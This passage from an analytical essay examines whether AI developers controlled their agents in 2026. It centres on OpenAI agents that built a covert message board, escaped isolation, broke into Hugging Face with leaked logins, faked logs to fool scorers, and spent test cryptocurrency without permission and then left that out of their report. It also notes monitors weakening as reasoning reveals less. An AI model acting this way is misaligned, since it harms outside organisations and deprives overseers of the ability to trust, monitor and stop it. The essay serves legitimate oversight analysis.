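Another advantage of managing people is that sensible employees ask before doing something drastic. Agents do this to some extent. In Anthropic's usage study, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help when the model's output reflects real uncertainty, but they don't protect against a confident mistake, such as an agent treating the live database as a test copy.

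The managers' reply is stronger if it says that supervisors should concentrate on the actions that matter. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include human oversight among ten principles for managing agents, in a companion to the *Singapore Consensus*. The *Consensus* is a July report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The list also includes least privilege, auditability and interruptibility, so the scheme doesn't depend on somebody reading every action. One way to combine these principles is to let low-stakes, reversible actions run and make the agent wait for a person where a mistake would be serious or permanent. Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest that requests state whether an action can be undone and require extra confirmation if it can't.

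The arithmetic supports this for 20 bots. At one action every ten seconds, they take 7,200 actions an hour. If 0.8% of those are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, about 58 need a decision, which takes less than eight minutes at Yan's pace. A thousand bots would produce about 23,000 irreversible actions in an eight-hour day. Judging them would take 50 hours, so it would need at least six people working full time.

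Even the supervisor of 20 bots would receive more than 50 requests within the first hour, and by the 50th request the testers were catching about 5% of dangerous commands. She might stay more alert if every request concerned something serious, but the participants in Yan's study approved nearly half the overreach that software had flagged for them. The labelling program missed 14% of forbidden tools, so it would also leave some irreversible actions off her list.

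AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system. A user who relies on an automated reviewer has the same difficulty and less information than the developer.

Some limits, like a cap on an agent's payroll payments, need no attention once they are set. A company can give an agent a copy of its customer database, so that a deletion destroys only the copy. The dinner agent could have a card that works once, at one restaurant, for up to £50. These limits wouldn't make the agent choose a better restaurant, but the user could stop watching it without risking the rest of her money.

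## Whether the developers controlled their own agents in 2026

A developer has far more control over an agent than its customers do. OpenAI trains its models, runs them in environments it sets up, decides what they may access and employs people to watch for intruders. If anyone can control AI, a developer should be able to. Yet in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the company took more than a week to find out that its own agents were responsible.

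Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI. On 26 August, it published a technical report that dates what the agents did and what its staff noticed, often to the minute. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, came out the same day. It focuses on the week of the break-in, so OpenAI is the main source for the dates from May and late July.

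### What OpenAI's staff knew, from May to July

The trouble began during training on ordinary office work. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files stored online, but it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way to do it and eventually tried, unsuccessfully, to get online through the package library, an internal service from which agents could fetch software. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the library asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, using the library as a message board, although OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work in isolation.

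By 26 May, agents had used the library to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. This was two weeks after the first note, and is the earliest that any OpenAI staff are known to have seen the problem.

The next warning came a month later. On 26 June, agents taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the library, and the following day a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and worked out that the agents were using the library as a message board and as a route to other systems, but they advised that there was no need to stop. California's complaint against OpenAI claims that the company took the activity for part of the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber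 perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). That mistake would be understandable, since a hacking test can be expected to set off security alerts, but the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and a message board between them was not part of the test.

Late on 4 July, the agents used the library so heavily that it crashed. Staff investigated the next day and found that intruders had gained administrator control of it. They took the library offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. METR's report dates the first of the new runs to 7 July in its description of scope, but to 8 July in another passage.

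OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the crash didn't yet know about the message board or understand what it meant. The staff on call had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May, but this information didn't reach the leaders before the tests resumed.

The repair worked for about a day. On 8 July agents reached the internet by a different route and set up a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 working, publicly exposed Hugging Face logins and shared them with the others. The next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a foothold in one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

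The break-in therefore began on 10 July if the logins count as part of it, or on 11 July if it began with entry to the servers. It ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, and METR's reading of the agents' records supports that date. Infobae reports that the complaint describes 17,600 actions against Hugging Face over a longer period, 9 to 16 July. The complaint may use 16 July because Hugging Face announced the attack that day.

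Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. This is strong evidence that OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done.

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents while investigating their attack on its own systems. On 19 July its monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems, where agents gained administrator control of a cluster of machines that day. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. If the agents had not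 also attacked OpenAI, the company might have taken much longer to link them to the Hugging Face attack.

The company took another nine days to stop everything. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the family of models behind most of the attack was shut down, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the main model. But on 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training) from the same family. That checkpoint had been handling little traffic, but it had stayed available for six days after the reported shutdown.

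### What the agents were trying to do

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to obtain a piece of data called a flag, which proves that it got in. The instructions clearly stated that the agent could use only the intended weakness and would fail if it used another method. METR cites an estimate that the task is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

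METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face. Almost all of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Roughly 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They didn't submit them because, according to a published paper on the test, the scorer also checked how an agent had obtained its flag. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how this scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

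OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the motive somewhat differently. It identifies agents looking up solutions online as a main cause. But the post also acknowledges that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. This fits METR's explanation better, because an agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it.

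Neither explanation suggests that any person wanted the attack. The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might help. Another waited until a third agent wrote "GO" on the board, then treated that agent's message as authorisation.

A small minority of agents refused to join the attack. One called it "clearly unethical," and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI can't rely on the model's scruples as a safeguard if they stop fewer than one agent in ten.

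The agents also interfered with the records people would need to check them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had faked part of the log so that it showed one command while the machine ran another. The cases METR found were small trials, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the graders and monitors used different records from the ones METR received. If agents can alter the logs, an overseer could check every line and still miss what happened.

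METR's evidence also has serious limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had no access to the research model. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read much of them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR warns that Sol made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and might have misled the investigators.

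METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It also writes that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, which affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and they are probably the best available account of what the agents did that week. But the investigation didn't cover the safeguards, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

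### Lost control or unused control

On one reading of these dates, OpenAI lost control. Nobody ordered the attack, the agents' instructions ruled out such methods, and OpenAI did not know about it, as Fortune (2026) noted, citing the technical report. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, but the agents found another within about a day, using flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. The victim ended the break-in before OpenAI connected its agents to it.

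On the other reading, people had control and did not use it. OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards so that the test would show what the models could do. It gave many agents the same login to the library and did not run its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI could have stopped the test in June, but the staff on call advised against it. Critics who call such events "model hazards" take this view.

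Later reporting supports the critics. In November, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's executives and board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Researchers often changed internal testing tools, and not every change received a rigorous security review. OpenAI replied that it regularly checks the security of its internal tools. The company has also conceded part of the argument. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

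Both readings are right about part of the period. Until 7 July, OpenAI could have kept the tests switched off, and it had enough warning to justify doing so. From 8 July until the alert on 19 July, it could in principle still have stopped the agents, but nobody there knew that they needed stopping. OpenAI chose to switch the tests back on, and it then lost control of the agents.

Whether a careful owner could have contained these agents is still disputed. The most direct test would be to put a comparable model in the environment that OpenAI has since rebuilt, give it equally impossible tasks and have an outside team watch. If the model repeatedly failed to get out, that would suggest adequate precautions were available and OpenAI had neglected them. If it escaped, OpenAI's negligence would explain less of what happened, and the claim that owners can control such agents would be harder to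 defend.

OpenAI ran a simpler experiment, measuring how often a model taking ExploitGym tried to compromise systems outside its task. When the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. This favours the view that control was available, but OpenAI designed the experiment after the break-in and calls some of the related results preliminary.

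A low rate is also less reassuring when agents share what they find. Suppose, for example, that the safeguards had cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven. Seven might have been enough, since one agent found the 14 logins and one discovered how to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information before hundreds of others followed. But so few agents might never have built a working message board, and without one, each would have had to find everything for itself.

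Messages between OpenAI's staff from May to early July could show whether the team that saw the message board in May told anyone with the authority to stop the tests, and whether anyone argued against resuming on 7 July. If a manager read the warnings and carried on, that manager had control and used it badly. If the warnings never reached a manager, the company could stop the agents but had no reliable way of deciding to do so.

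Investigators would also need to know what made the agents behave like this. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent researchers to study the motives behind serious incidents and how training and use produced them. OpenAI has found that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. In one exercise, an agent had to make a post on a simulated social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took full control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and received a reward. If training rewards this behaviour, better restrictions will contain it without removing its cause.

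In November OpenAI announced a pilot that could produce some of this evidence. Four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, will have access to experimental models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. Apollo can study only the models and training periods agreed beforehand, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

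### Other incidents in 2026

Incidents have also involved developers other than OpenAI and victims other than Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, although many were less serious than a break-in.

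In early September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not told the public about the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's history, without which outsiders could not have examined what the agents had done.

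OpenAI had disclosed six new incidents by 17 September (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). On 25 September it said that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). By the start of October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

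OpenAI disclosed four more incidents on 16 October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. Inc. Russia reports that California's complaint also mentions Australian government websites. According to Infobae, the complaint accuses the agents of entering a foreign government's health databases without permission.

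An incident on 20 September is a better test of OpenAI's new precautions because it happened after the company tightened its rules. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent got past a filter on internet access during a training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run.

| Incident | Was the act instructed? | What the owner knew | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
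| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | No. The task was to attack an assigned test program | Staff had seen earlier escapes, but learned of this attack only after an alert on 19 July | Hugging Face ended it within three days. OpenAI found the last available checkpoint on 29 July |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations, from April | The models were taking security tests, which were misconfigured | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Three to four months from the earliest tests to disclosure |
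| Two "critical" OpenAI incidents, disclosed in October | No, by Forlini's account, which calls them "rogue" | OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them at the time | Months until discovery or disclosure |
| An agent in OpenAI's training run, 20 September | No. It got past a filter on internet access | OpenAI found out and stopped the run | A wider pause followed after five days |

The September incident went better for OpenAI than the other incidents did. Its barriers again failed to contain the agent, but this time the company appears to have learned of the problem from its own systems, and it did not continue the run. Its new rules may be part of the reason. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor detects something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. In July the agents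 took less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so an hour's delay would have left time to intervene.

One success is not much to judge by, though, and the public record is biased because it contains only incidents that somebody noticed. Even some of those are missing. California says that OpenAI had made public only 27 of the 80 or more losses of control it reported. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far wouldn't cover events like the one at DSEwiki. Outsiders therefore depend on the company to report such events voluntarily.

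In October, OpenAI disclosed that a research agent had spent cryptocurrency from a test wallet without permission and then left the spending out of its report (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*). The loss hardly matters in a test, but a manager who supervises agents by reading their summaries would have seen nothing wrong.

### Tests with the safeguards turned down

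OpenAI stresses that these agents were set up differently from the ones its customers use. For the ExploitGym tests, the company had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the instructions that tell Codex to stay within bounds and the automated reviewer that checks its riskier commands. OpenAI later ran this reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

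OpenAI also allowed some of the agents far more reasoning than its products offer, and those that reasoned longer were more likely to join the message board. Because of these differences, a customer who asks Codex to tidy a spreadsheet is very unlikely to set off an attack on another company, and the break-in can't be used to estimate how often ordinary agents escape.

But a test shouldn't harm people outside it. A developer that removes a safeguard needs other barriers to make up for it, and OpenAI's other barriers failed. An owner that can control its agents only while every safeguard is on has less control than one that can safely switch some off.

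The behaviour began during ordinary tasks, not hacking tests. The agents in the 8 and 12 May incidents were working on tasks with missing files, a common office problem. They were still in training, where product safeguards were often absent, but nobody had asked them to attack anything. GPT-5.6 Sol played only a small part in the break-in, but customers can buy it. Their version differs from the one that attacked Hugging Face mainly in the safeguards around it.

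Users can switch off some of this protection, such as permission checks, as many did in Claude Code. This removes one of the layers that OpenAI credits with keeping its products safe, but it doesn't recreate the conditions of July, because other safeguards remain.

The developers' monitoring may also become less effective. OpenAI believes chain-of-thought monitors would have caught the July agents early, but these monitors depend on a model writing down what it is about to do. According to Fortune, OpenAI's tests found that the written reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. The monitors can still check an agent's actions, but they may give less warning before it acts.

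### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI used its power to halt its own work several times after July. It locked away the research model and delayed its most advanced training. In August it began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company says the work caused significant costs and delays.

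These decisions are evidence that OpenAI had control of its agents. Andreessen and Thompson argued in 2023 that people could always switch a machine off, and OpenAI's models did stop when the company stopped running them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an agent prevented a shutdown. The company also accepted delays to its most valuable products, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought it could not influence the agents' behaviour.

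OpenAI announced a wider pause on 25 September, five days after the escape from the training run, halting training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. According to California's complaint, as Infobae reports it, the pause lasted five days and the work had restarted by 1 October. Five days may have been enough to fix a particular gap, but it can't have allowed much time to learn whether a model could get round the new safeguards.

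At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Shelving it was a good decision, and it suggests that OpenAI had begun to treat such behaviour as a reason not to sell a model. In doing so, OpenAI also admitted that it could not yet rely on the model to stay within its limits, even though it controlled whether to sell it.

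OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Inc. Russia had reported that the release was uncertain and might be delayed, but OpenAI did not confirm any connection with the security incidents. The company may have corrected the problem in GPT-6.1 before this release, which would give it some control over what its agents try to do. It may instead have found safeguards strong enough to make up for the problem. In that case, control still depends on those safeguards being switched on and on somebody responding to their alarms.
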